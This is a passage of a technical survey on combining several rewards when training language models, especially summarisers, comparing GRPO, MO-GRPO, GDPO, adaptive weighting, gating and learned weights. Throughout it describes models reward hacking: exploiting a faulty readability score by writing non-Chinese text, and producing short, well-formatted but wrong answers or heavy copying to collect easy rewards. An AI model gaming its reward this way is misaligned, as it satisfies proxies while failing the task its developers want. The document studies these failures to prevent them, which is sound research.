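Rewards for single sentences are older than ASC. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the errors in answers written from given passages, again using ASQA questions. They used these marks to train three reward models. The first checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, the second checks each sentence for factual errors, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. During PPO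 training, they applied each reward at the end of the text it covered, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

This located errors more precisely than a single preference score could. The completeness model predicted people's comparisons with 70.9% accuracy, while a model trained on overall preferences reached 57.2%. Human evaluators also found fewer factual errors after training with the three rewards than after training with overall preference. They rated the answers from the three-reward training better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%.

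The three rewards still competed with one another. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance and got three quite different models:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance score | Factual score | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **0.637** | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | **0.860** | **0.241** | 110 |

This is partly a real conflict, since background information makes an answer more complete but less direct, but copying also contributed. The longest answers drew heavily on the passages, and many of the factual reward model's mistakes were on sentences that reworded the passages freely. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average length rose to 179 and the model copied large amounts of text.

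The relevance reward therefore limited copying only when the copied text was irrelevant. ASC withholds credit from a copied sentence even if it answers the question perfectly. The two methods also assign credit differently. In PPO, later rewards affect the advantage of earlier words, so a sentence can receive credit for what follows it. Pham and colleagues describe their sentence-level support reward as similar in style to this earlier work, but their reward includes no relevance or completeness score. Their comparison therefore does not show that ASC beats all three rewards together.

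*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also added scores instead of penalties, for a model that answers from memory. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Training for the share of correct claims alone raised that share from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a language model preferred the new answers to the original ones only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for beating the original model's answer in a direct comparison raised the preference to 54.4%, with the share of correct claims almost as high, at 68.1%.

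Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce these gains, though they used only a tenth of the training steps and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In their run, the relevance reward had little influence, and 36% of the model's biographies contained true but off-topic claims. A relevance reward helps only if it outweighs the reward the model can get from padding.

### What summaries would need

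No one has reported training a summariser with ASC, and its tests would need changing to work on summaries. The first difficulty is that a good summary may repeat the source's wording. A summary of a US bill might say "The bill amends the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act." At least seven of those ten words would match the source, so the sentence would count as copied and receive no reward. A copy test for summaries would have to exempt names, legal terms, figures and quoted speech. Pham and colleagues say that where users prefer verbatim quotation, the plain faithfulness reward already produces it.

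Some developers want more copying. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains a model to put fragments of the source directly into its answers, on the grounds that copied text is its own evidence. With only 365 training examples, the method improved results on a test of faithfulness to given documents by 12.2% to 24.5%. Copying is reasonable for legal or medical text, where a small change of wording can change the meaning. It has a greater drawback in summaries, because whole copied sentences include details that a short text should leave out.

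One possible compromise is to reward a model for quoting relevant passages. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) does this for models that reason over long documents. Its reward adds points for word sequences shared with the important evidence and subtracts points for those shared with irrelevant text. This requires labels showing which passages matter. For summaries, a developer could derive these labels from human-written references, but faults in the references would then affect the reward.

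ASC could also treat copying as neutral by giving copied sentences the average credit of the other sentences in the group. A sentence with average credit has an advantage of zero, so training would neither encourage nor discourage copying. This would be gentler than giving copied sentences the same credit as false statements, but it is untested.

Discouraging copying is riskier when nothing checks that the source supports the summary. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* used a novelty reward with a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for ROUGE. This reward was in effect an early copy penalty, and a summariser could earn it with false sentences as easily as with true ones.

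The test for vacuous sentences is harder to adapt, because a summary doesn't answer a question. The article's headline could be used in place of the question. Under the headline "Council votes to close library", the sentence "The article is about a library" would rightly earn nothing, but neither would "The council voted to close the library", which is the most important sentence in the summary.

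Sentence-level training works for summaries. *Text2Grad* (2025) rewards individual stretches of text in summaries of Reddit posts, and it outperformed PPO with a single reward per summary on all its measures. But the goal was to match human-written references, so the result is not evidence about faithfulness.

A summariser would also need something to keep its summaries short and free of repetition. ASC judges each sentence separately, so a policy can earn credit twice by stating the same fact in two ways. It also doesn't reward brevity, and Qwen3.5-9B's answers grew from an average of 97 words to 109. Scores for length and coverage could correct this, but the developer would again have to decide how to weight them.

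## Why a combined reward drifts to its noisiest or easiest part

The weights assigned to several scores do not alone determine how much each one influences training. A score that varies widely between sampled texts can outweigh a steadier one, and training can favour a score that is easy to raise over a harder one. The clearest experiments on both effects come from translation, mathematics, programming and answers with citations. None of them trained a summariser, but most used GRPO on a sum of rewards, which is also how several summarisers have been trained.

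### The score that varies most

Suppose a developer adds two rewards, R₁ and R₂. GRPO then computes the advantage A from their total, dividing by σ, the total's standard deviation within the group.

The correlation between R₁ and the advantage A shows how closely training follows R₁. The covariance of R₁ with the total is the variance of R₁ plus its covariance with R₂. Dividing by σ gives the covariance with A, and dividing by σ₁, the standard deviation of R₁, turns this into a correlation:

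$$\text{Corr}(R_1, A) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \text{Cov}(R_1, R_2)}{\sigma_1\,\sigma}$$

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any number of rewards, assuming a very large group. If the two rewards are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the correlation is σ₁/σ.

Suppose a summariser's faithfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group, and its brevity scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.255. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with faithfulness and 0.98 with brevity, even though the developer weighted them equally.

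If the two scores conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between faithfulness and the advantage falls to −0.33, so the more faithful summaries in a group tend to receive lower advantages. Training would then push faithfulness down even though the reward includes it at full weight.

The formula treats useful variation and random error alike. A scorer that assigned marks at random could dominate the advantage if its marks varied widely. Such errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning from the other rewards. In a simulated choice among 50 options, Ichihara and colleagues added random noise to three rewards, with standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

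Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, has the same weakness, because dividing every total in a group by the same number does not change which reward the total follows.

### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{k}\frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

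In the example above, faithfulness and brevity would now each have a 0.71 correlation with the advantage if they were unrelated, and 0.50 if they conflicted. The units of a reward also stop mattering, whereas with an ordinary sum, measuring length in characters instead of words can reverse the ranking of two summaries.

Li, Xu and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea in their multi-document summariser. They divided each weight by a standard deviation measured once on a sample of the training data, whereas MO-GRPO recalculates it for every group.

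Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation with two rewards. One was BLEURT, a trained score that compares a translation with a human reference. The other measured how easy the text is to read, using TRank for Chinese. On the Chinese test texts, BLEURT's standard deviation was less than 0.1, while TRank's was mostly about 1 or more. These figures describe variation across texts, not within a group, but they suggest that readability had about ten times as much influence as BLEURT.

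TRank also had a fault, because it gave good marks to text that was not in Chinese. Llama-3.2-3B learned to exploit this. In a second round of training, the researchers added a large penalty whenever a language detector did not recognise the output as Chinese. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's:

| Training | Not Chinese | Preferred to untrained | Not Chinese, after repair | Preferred, after repair |
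|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | **5.6%** | **71.7%** | **0.6%** | **74.0%** |

MO-GRPO led GRPO by 38.5 points with the original reward and by 2.5 points after the repair. Most of the damage therefore came from a faulty proxy, and the difference in scale amplified its effect. Normalising each reward separately is most useful against unnoticed faults, since developers can repair the ones they know about.

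Normalisation can also use a mean and standard deviation fixed in advance for each reward, instead of ones calculated within each group. In a further translation test, the researchers took these figures from older data. They saw no reward hacking, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. This supports the method that Li, Xu and colleagues used, which needs less computation. But the mean and spread of the scores differed between news, literature and social media, so figures measured on one kind of text may not suit another.

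Normalising within a group has a cost of its own. GRPO can already enlarge trivial differences in the total, and separate normalisation can do so for every single score. Suppose four summaries have almost identical fluency scores:

| Summary | Faithfulness | Fluency | Advantage, GRPO on the sum | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.910 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.912 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
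| C | 0.50 | 0.912 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.912 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Summary A is as faithful as B and only 0.002 less fluent, yet when each reward is normalised separately, A receives the lowest advantage of the four, below two unfaithful summaries. This could happen often with a modern summariser, because nearly all its sentences are fluent. Setting a minimum value for the standard deviation would prevent it.

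Normalisation also cannot resolve a conflict between rewards. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions, using a reward model that favours long answers and a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers think it is best to stay close to the starting model when rewards conflict like this, but a developer gains little from a run that improves neither score.

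They had no human raters, and their tests with language models never combined more than two rewards.

### What GDPO adds

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward within its group and add the results. They then normalise these sums again over the whole training batch, which contains many prompts:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{A_{\text{sum}} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}$$

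This keeps the size of the updates stable when a developer adds more rewards. Without this step, some of their runs failed to converge.

The GDPO paper argues for separate normalisation mainly because normalising the combined reward loses information, not because the rewards differ in scale. For example, two groups might each contain two outputs scored on two pass-or-fail tests. The worse output fails both tests in each group, while the better output passes one test in the first group and both in the second. GRPO gives the better output the same advantage in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Under GDPO, the output that passes both tests gets twice the advantage before the batch step.

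Liu and colleagues overstate the benefit of GDPO in another example, where two outputs pass only the first of two tests and a third passes only the second. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. But the normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first test and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 on the second, so with equal weights each output's scores sum to zero.

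GDPO still did better in the experiments. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for keeping to the limit. Before this training, the model was correct on 29.8% of problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. GRPO reduced the share of answers over the limit to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO reduced that share further, to 6.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy, which was 29.4%.

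With either method, however, the model learned the length limit first. It earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. With a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed it. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so their scales were similar, and the model learned the length limit first because that reward was easier to earn.

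### Short, tidy and wrong

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded how quickly an easy reward can dominate training. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with three equally weighted scores between 0 and 1. The accuracy score depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the format score depends on whether the reasoning and the answer are between the required markers. The length score is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000.

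Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Such an answer scores 2 points, the same as a correct answer of acceptable length with a formatting error.

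A policy in this state has trouble recovering, because GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers that the policy samples. If all the problems were equally hard, a group of eight answers would contain no correct one 9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% of the time at 0.090. In those groups, the accuracy score contributes nothing to the advantage. The same drop in accuracy also lowers the score's standard deviation across all answers from 0.44 to 0.29, so the rewards' difference in scale adds to their difference in difficulty.

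### Weights that follow the weakest score

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It keeps running estimates of each score's mean μ, standard deviation s and latest change Δ, and combines them into a priority:

$$U_k = \underbrace{\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_k)\big)}_{\text{shortfall}} \times \underbrace{\Big(1 + \lambda\frac{s_k}{\mu_k}\Big)}_{\text{volatility}} \times \underbrace{\text{softplus}\big(-k_p\Delta_k\big)}_{\text{lack of progress}}$$

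Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of all the means, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is smooth and always positive. The constants k_s, λ and k_p set how strongly each part counts. The program then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy, format and length are all pass-or-fail scores, with accuracy averaging 0.10 and the other two averaging 0.95, and none of them is changing. With the constants from the mathematics experiments (5 for k_s and 1 for λ), the weight on accuracy becomes 2.87 and the other two weights become 0.07 each. A short, tidy, wrong answer now earns 0.13 points. The volatility part contributes to this because it also raises the weight of difficult rewards, since s/μ is large for a pass-or-fail score whenever success is rare.

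The results below are averages over three sets of problems, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | **94.4** | **94.2** | **75.4** |
| Adaptive weights | **60.7** | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The adaptive weights raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights but lowered the format score by 24 points and the length score by 25. The adaptive run therefore did worse on the average of the three scores, which is what equal weights optimise. It is better only for someone who values accuracy more than about 2.1 times as much as each of the other scores. Nearly everyone does in mathematics, but that preference comes from outside the reward. Part of the loss also reflects a real conflict between the scores, since hard problems need long reasoning and some answers reached the token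 limit before the model could write the closing marker.

Fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as each of the other scores raised accuracy only to 45.9. Yuan and colleagues also tried an earlier adaptive rule that favours whichever score has recently improved most. It reached 51.2 for accuracy, with format and length both above 95, so a developer who cares a lot about format might prefer it.

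Their experiments on answers with citations are closer to summarisation. One score measured whether the answer contained the right content, and the other whether the cited passages supported it. Replacing equal weights with adaptive ones raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. Both scores improved, so the low correctness under equal weights did not come from a real conflict between the two.

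One of the bad answers shows how a summariser could fail in the same way. The retrieved text contained the answer, Rob Davies. The model wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry and cited the relevant document, but never gave the name. An entailment classifier would not penalise a summary for that kind of omission.

Adaptive weights have less to correct when the scores already rise together. In a test with highly correlated scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, adaptive weights raised Llama's average only from 81.0 to 81.6. UniEval's relevance and coherence scores overlap too, which might limit the benefit for summaries in the same way. The main results come from single training runs. Other researchers have tested different weight schedules on summaries.

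### Why equal rewards favour the easy action

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this kind of failure. They consider a policy that answers a single prompt by choosing one of three actions. The policy receives two pass-or-fail rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity.

- The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary one as well with probability η.
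- The intended action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing.
- The third action never earns anything.

A high η means that a single answer can easily satisfy both rewards, and a high ρ means that a serious attempt usually succeeds. Take η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. The intended action earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Suppose that the developer really values the primary reward at 0.9 and the auxiliary one at 0.1:

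| Action | Primary | Auxiliary | Plain sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0.190 |
| Intended | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | **0.829** |

The sum is 0.09 higher for the easy action, although the intended action is worth more than four times as much. In general the difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so the easy action has the higher sum whenever both probabilities are below 1.

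The theorem covers every combining rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the total when an answer passes another test, and gives more for passing one test than for passing none. It assumes that η and ρ are below 1, that groups contain at least two answers, and that each update equals its expected value. Under these assumptions, GRPO's probability of choosing the easy action approaches 1 from any starting point.

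Part of this conclusion follows directly from the reward, since a good optimiser should choose the more reliable kind of success when both earn the same amount. The theorem also shows that a good starting model only delays this. In a simulation that began with the intended action at 45% and the easy one at 5%, GRPO at first made the intended action more likely, then switched to the easy one, which reached 99% after 10,235 updates. With η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a start of 19% for the intended action and 1% for the easy one, the easy action took about a million updates to reach 99%, so a real training run might finish long before that.

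A larger weight on the primary reward works in this example. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is the true value, and the intended action scores highest. On hard problems, however, GRPO can cancel the weights. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and one of them is short. The short answer gets 0.1 and the rest get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short answer has an advantage of 2.65, which would be the same if the weight on brevity were 0.5 or 0.001.

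Li and colleagues saw this in training. They rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for correct answers and for answers that were negative numbers, though only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. With every weight they tried on the second reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, the model ended up giving negative answers almost every time. The larger Qwen3-4B did not do so at a weight of 0.1, but it collapsed at the same weight when the second reward was for brevity. In their calculations, the weights work as expected if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, but they trained that version only with equal weights.

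### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Their own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), multiplies the whole reward by the primary one. With P for the primary reward, A for the auxiliary one and λ for the size of the bonus:

$$R = P\,\frac{1 + \lambda A}{1 + \lambda}$$

At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example above, the easy action now earns 0.10 on average and the intended one 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then approaches the intended action from any starting point, as long as η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

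They tested the gate on mathematics, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. The measure pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct. Qwen3-4B gave these results:

| Training | pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | **0.634** | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of the two rewards | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
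| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | **33.2%** |

A nine-token answer is just a guess in the required format. These guesses still beat the untrained model, probably because most of that model's answers hit the 512-token limit. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate made answers 44% shorter and lowered pass@4 by 0.053.

With the gate, the model seems to have shortened its answers in general rather than selectively. About 70% of its answers were under 200 tokens, but only 33% were both short and correct, so more than a third were short and wrong. Short wrong answers get no reward, but neither do long wrong ones. The gate reduced accuracy more in two Llama models, where the limit was 128 tokens. Their accuracy was 0.766 after training on correctness alone, and 0.657 and 0.627 with the gate. Every other method that shortened Llama's answers also reduced accuracy,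 which suggests that brevity and accuracy conflict at that limit.

Liu and colleagues had already tried a similar gate, giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the gate raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect once the gate was in place.

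These results bear on the product rules that others have used for summaries and simplified text. If both scores are pass-or-fail, their product is 1 only when an answer passes both tests. In the theorem's example, the easy and the intended action each pass both with probability 0.1, so the product does not favour the intended one. Li and colleagues tested the equivalent rule of taking the lower score, and Qwen3-4B's outputs again collapsed to nine tokens. They also tested the transformation that Wang and colleagues designed to make a sum behave like "and". With pass-or-fail scores, it produces the same GRPO advantages as the plain sum. Both rules need graded scores, such as UniEval's, to distinguish a balanced text from a lopsided one.

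### Does normalisation suffice?

Ichihara and colleagues present normalising each reward separately as a remedy for reward hacking with several objectives, and Liu and colleagues recommend it as a better default than GRPO. Yuan and colleagues found that it helped but did not fully solve the problem. In their mathematics experiments, switching from GRPO to GDPO with equal weights raised accuracy from 37.5 to 52.5, still below the untrained model's 55.9. Adding adaptive weights to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.2.

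Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about MO-GRPO, which collapsed in all their main tests on mathematics and programming. They say it fails in the same way as a sum of rewards. However, they explain in an appendix that their theorem does not cover it. MO-GRPO can give different advantages to two answers that each pass one test, depending on how rare each success is in the group, and the proof doesn't allow for this.

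For MO-GRPO, their calculations instead suggest a threshold at η of about 0.18, with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight. Training moves towards the easy action below that value, while above it the outcome depends on where training starts. Separate normalisation can therefore work when good answers often satisfy both rewards.

This may explain why the experiments disagree. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 4,000 tokens, and their models learned to solve many problems within it. Li and colleagues set a limit of 200, but their model trained only for correctness needed 310 on average, so few serious attempts could earn both rewards. The models and problems also differed, and nobody has compared the two limits in one experiment. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, but its batch step would probably not have prevented the collapse, because it multiplies all advantages in a batch by the same number.

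The translation experiments had a different problem, because one reward varied about ten times as much as the other. Normalisation corrects that, but it has much less to correct when both rewards are pass-or-fail, since their scales are already similar. A developer can tell these problems apart by recording each score separately, along with its standard deviation within groups. If the deviations differ greatly, rescaling is the first thing to try. If they are similar, and one score rises to its maximum while another falls, the model is probably improving the easier score at the expense of the other.

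### What a summary has in place of a correct answer

A gate needs a primary reward, and Li and colleagues offer a way to choose one automatically. They train the model for 300 steps on each reward alone, then pick the reward that moved the policy least from its starting point, measured per token. They reason that shortcuts, such as nine-token guesses, differ greatly from the starting model's usual text. This method selected correctness in every experiment. They leave the case of several primary rewards, or none, to future work.

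The method could easily choose badly for summaries. A score that hardly varies gives the policy little to learn, so the method might choose a fluency score that is already near its maximum because that score moves the policy least. It might also fail to detect a reward that leads to more copying. Pham and colleagues' model already copied a good deal before training, so such a reward need not move the policy very far.

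Faithfulness is the most natural choice for the gate, since a false summary is of little use however short or fluent it is. But a faithful summary may tell the reader almost nothing, whereas a correct answer in mathematics completes the task. A faithfulness gate would let such a summary through, so the other scores would have to reward fuller ones.

The gate would also depend on its classifier's accuracy. Roit and colleagues' classifier came to accept nearly all of their trained model's summaries, including many that human raters found unsupported. A gate that passes nearly every summary has almost no effect on training. A stricter threshold would reject more false statements, but it would also reject true ones in unusual wording and so encourage copying.

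Relevance could also serve as the gate. Liu and colleagues advise making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, and covering the important content of a long article is harder than being brief or fluent. A bare headline would then get no reward for being brief. However, the available measures of relevance are weak. Requiring both faithfulness and relevance would rule out more bad summaries, but early in training every summary in a group might fail, leaving GRPO with nothing to compare.

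A gate can rule out an unacceptable summary, but the choice between acceptable ones still depends on the weights. Suppose the three invented summaries of the library closure must score at least 0.8 for faithfulness to earn any reward. The false headline scores 0.40, so it earns nothing, whatever the weight on brevity. The full and short summaries both score 0.95 and pass. If relevance has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.2, the full summary earns 0.42 and the short one 0.40. If both weights are 0.3, the full summary earns 0.36 and the short one 0.42.

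## Setting the weights: from references, during training or afterwards

Even with a gate on faithfulness, someone has to decide how much relevance to give up for brevity. People who write reference summaries make that decision every time, and researchers can try to infer it from what they wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022) applied it to news articles and how-to guides in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*.

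### Inferring the weights from references

Their reward is a weighted sum of four scores: ROUGE-L, novelty (new word sequences), coverage (words taken from the article) and compression. Compression appears to be the summary's length as a percentage of the article's, since the longest summaries have the highest values.

Fu and colleagues assume that people write a summary y with a probability proportional to $e^{R(y)}$, where R is the reward, and look for the weights that make the references most probable. This leads to a simple update for the weight $\phi_k$ on each score $C_k$, with a step size η:

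$$\phi_k \leftarrow \phi_k + \eta\,\big(\overline{C}_k^{\text{ references}} - \overline{C}_k^{\text{ model}}\big)$$

A weight rises when the references score higher on average than the model's summaries, and falls when they score lower. The average for the model's summaries counts some more than others, so that it represents the summaries the current reward would favour. The weights start out equal. In each epoch, the program updates them using 100 references and 100 summaries by the model, then holds them fixed while it trains the model with the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues.

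On CNN/DailyMail, BART-base copied almost everything after imitation training, so the rule should raise the weight on novelty and lower the one on coverage. Over 20 epochs, the weight on coverage did decline, while those on ROUGE and novelty stayed positive. The last column below comes from FactCC, an automatic faithfulness classifier that played no part in training:

| Summaries | ROUGE-L | Novelty | Coverage | Compression | FactCC |
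|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 14.1 | 99.2 | 15.2 | **82.7** |
| ROUGE reward | 41.9 | 26.0 | 98.8 | 16.4 | 75.1 |
| Learned weights | **42.2** | 58.8 | 96.7 | 13.8 | 57.2 |
| References | – | 78.0 | 84.0 | 13.5 | 41.4 |

The learned weights moved the model towards the references on every score. Weighting the same four scores equally did clearly worse, with a ROUGE-L of only 40.7. With the larger BART-large, ROUGE-L was 38.8 with equal weights, 41.2 with imitation training and 43.2 with learned weights. Adding rewards with badly chosen weights can therefore be worse than adding none, at least by ROUGE-L.

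The evidence from human judges is weaker. Three judges compared summaries of 100 articles from the learned-weight model and the ROUGE-reward model, and chose the learned-weight model's summary 55.7% of the time. Two judges agreed on only 57% of the comparisons. They were asked only which summary was more like the reference, and they read the article only when they could not decide.

### When the references are unfaithful

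FactCC's score fell by 25 points, yet Fu and colleagues list factuality among the improvements because they treat a score closer to the references' as better. The classifier may be responsible for part of the fall. The experts recruited by Fabbri and colleagues rated CNN/DailyMail references 4.47 out of 5 for faithfulness, but FactCC gives the references only 41 out of 100, so it probably penalises rewording as well as error. Any move away from copying also brings some loss. Linear interpolation between the imitation-trained model and the references gives a FactCC score of about 54 at a novelty of 58.8, and Fu and colleagues' model scored 57. By FactCC, the only measure available, it was slightly more faithful than its novelty would predict but still much less faithful than the imitation-trained model.

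On WikiHow's how-to guides, the reference summaries scored 88.7 on FactCC. The learned weights raised novelty from 81.1 to 91.3 and lowered FactCC only from 92.9 to 92.2. What the method learns about faithfulness seems to depend heavily on who wrote the references.

Adding an entailment score as a fifth component would not solve the problem. The update rule lowers a weight whenever the references score lower than the model, and on CNN/DailyMail the references score 41 points lower on FactCC. The rule would therefore reduce the weight on faithfulness and eventually make it negative. XSum would also be a risky source of weights, because raters found most of its references unsupported.

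A developer could reduce this risk by checking the references first. Each weight update needs only 100 of them, so people could verify a small set by hand. The ROUGE score and the next-word loss would still train the model to match the unchecked references in the rest of the training data.

### Weights that follow the spread of the scores

Weights can also change during training without a reference to imitate. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe that a model learns to score well on some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every output scores well on one quality, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but with a fixed weight that noise still influences the updates.

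Their method, stage-aware dynamic weighting, measures how far each reward still varies. For every training batch, it divides the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each score by its mean $\mu_k$, which gives the coefficient of variation, and sets the weights in proportion:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k} \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

Suppose quality scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and conciseness scores average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.475. The coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) are 0.2 and 0.05, so quality gets a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2. If the coefficient for quality later falls to 0.05 too, the weights return to 0.5 each.

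This is nearly the reverse of Li and colleagues' rule, which divides each weight by its reward's standard deviation. Before their extra factor of two for topics, that rule would give quality 0.25 and conciseness 0.75 in this example. Under GRPO, a reward's influence depends on its weight times its spread. If the spread within groups resembles that of the batch, quality has about three times the influence of conciseness with equal weights, the same influence under their rule, and twelve times the influence under SAW.

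Which is better depends on why the scores vary. SAW directs training towards what the model has yet to learn if that is the cause of the variation, but it amplifies the error if the cause is an erratic scorer. He and colleagues also combine their weights with GDPO, which first rescales every reward to the same spread, so the weights no longer compound a difference in scale.

The coefficient also depends on where a scale starts. Adding 10 points to every conciseness score halves the coefficient, and so cuts the weight, without changing the summaries. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters most for learned reward models whose scores have no natural zero.

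They tested the method on Reddit posts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 2,560 posts for training and 256 for evaluation. A Gemini model scored quality and conciseness from 0 to 10. The gradient baseline, which Lu and colleagues developed on mathematics problems, gives more weight to rewards whose gradients align with the overall direction of training.

| Training | Quality | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
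| None | 7.34 | 7.35 | 14.69 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 8.71 | 9.49 | 18.20 |
| GRPO, gradient weights | 9.11 | 9.64 | 18.76 |
| GRPO, SAW | 9.15 | 9.65 | 18.80 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 9.10 | 9.70 | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient weights | 9.17 | **9.77** | 18.94 |
| GDPO, SAW | **9.35** | 9.72 | **19.07** |

SAW improved both scores over equal weights, so the GRPO run with equal weights had not reached the Pareto front. However, GDPO with equal weights reached the same total as GRPO with SAW, so normalising each reward separately helped as much as changing the weights. Using both added a further 0.27 points out of 20, but He and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between training runs.

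SAW's main advantage over the gradient method is that it adds less training time. In a separate experiment on using software tools, SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient method added between 159% and 189%. That experiment also fits the idea of stages better than the Reddit one does. The reward for correct tool calls levelled off after about 30 steps while the reward for format kept rising, so SAW shifted weight to format. On Reddit, neither reward levelled off early, and the weights kept adjusting as both scores changed.

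The same Gemini model scored summaries with the same instructions in training and in evaluation, so any writing habit it scores too highly would raise both the reward and the evaluation score. The instructions also fix a trade-off between accuracy and content, which SAW cannot change because a single quality score covers both. A summary gets 5 or 6 if it either misreads a secondary detail or leaves out the main point, so anyone who considers one fault much worse than the other would have to rewrite the instructions.

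### Averaging finished models

A developer who cannot choose the balance in advance could train a model for every plausible set of weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper way to get a range of models. They train one model on each reward alone, then average the models' internal parameters. For two models with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

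If a parameter is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, it becomes 0.3 at λ = 0.25. The result is a single model that runs at the usual speed, and a user can change λ without further training.

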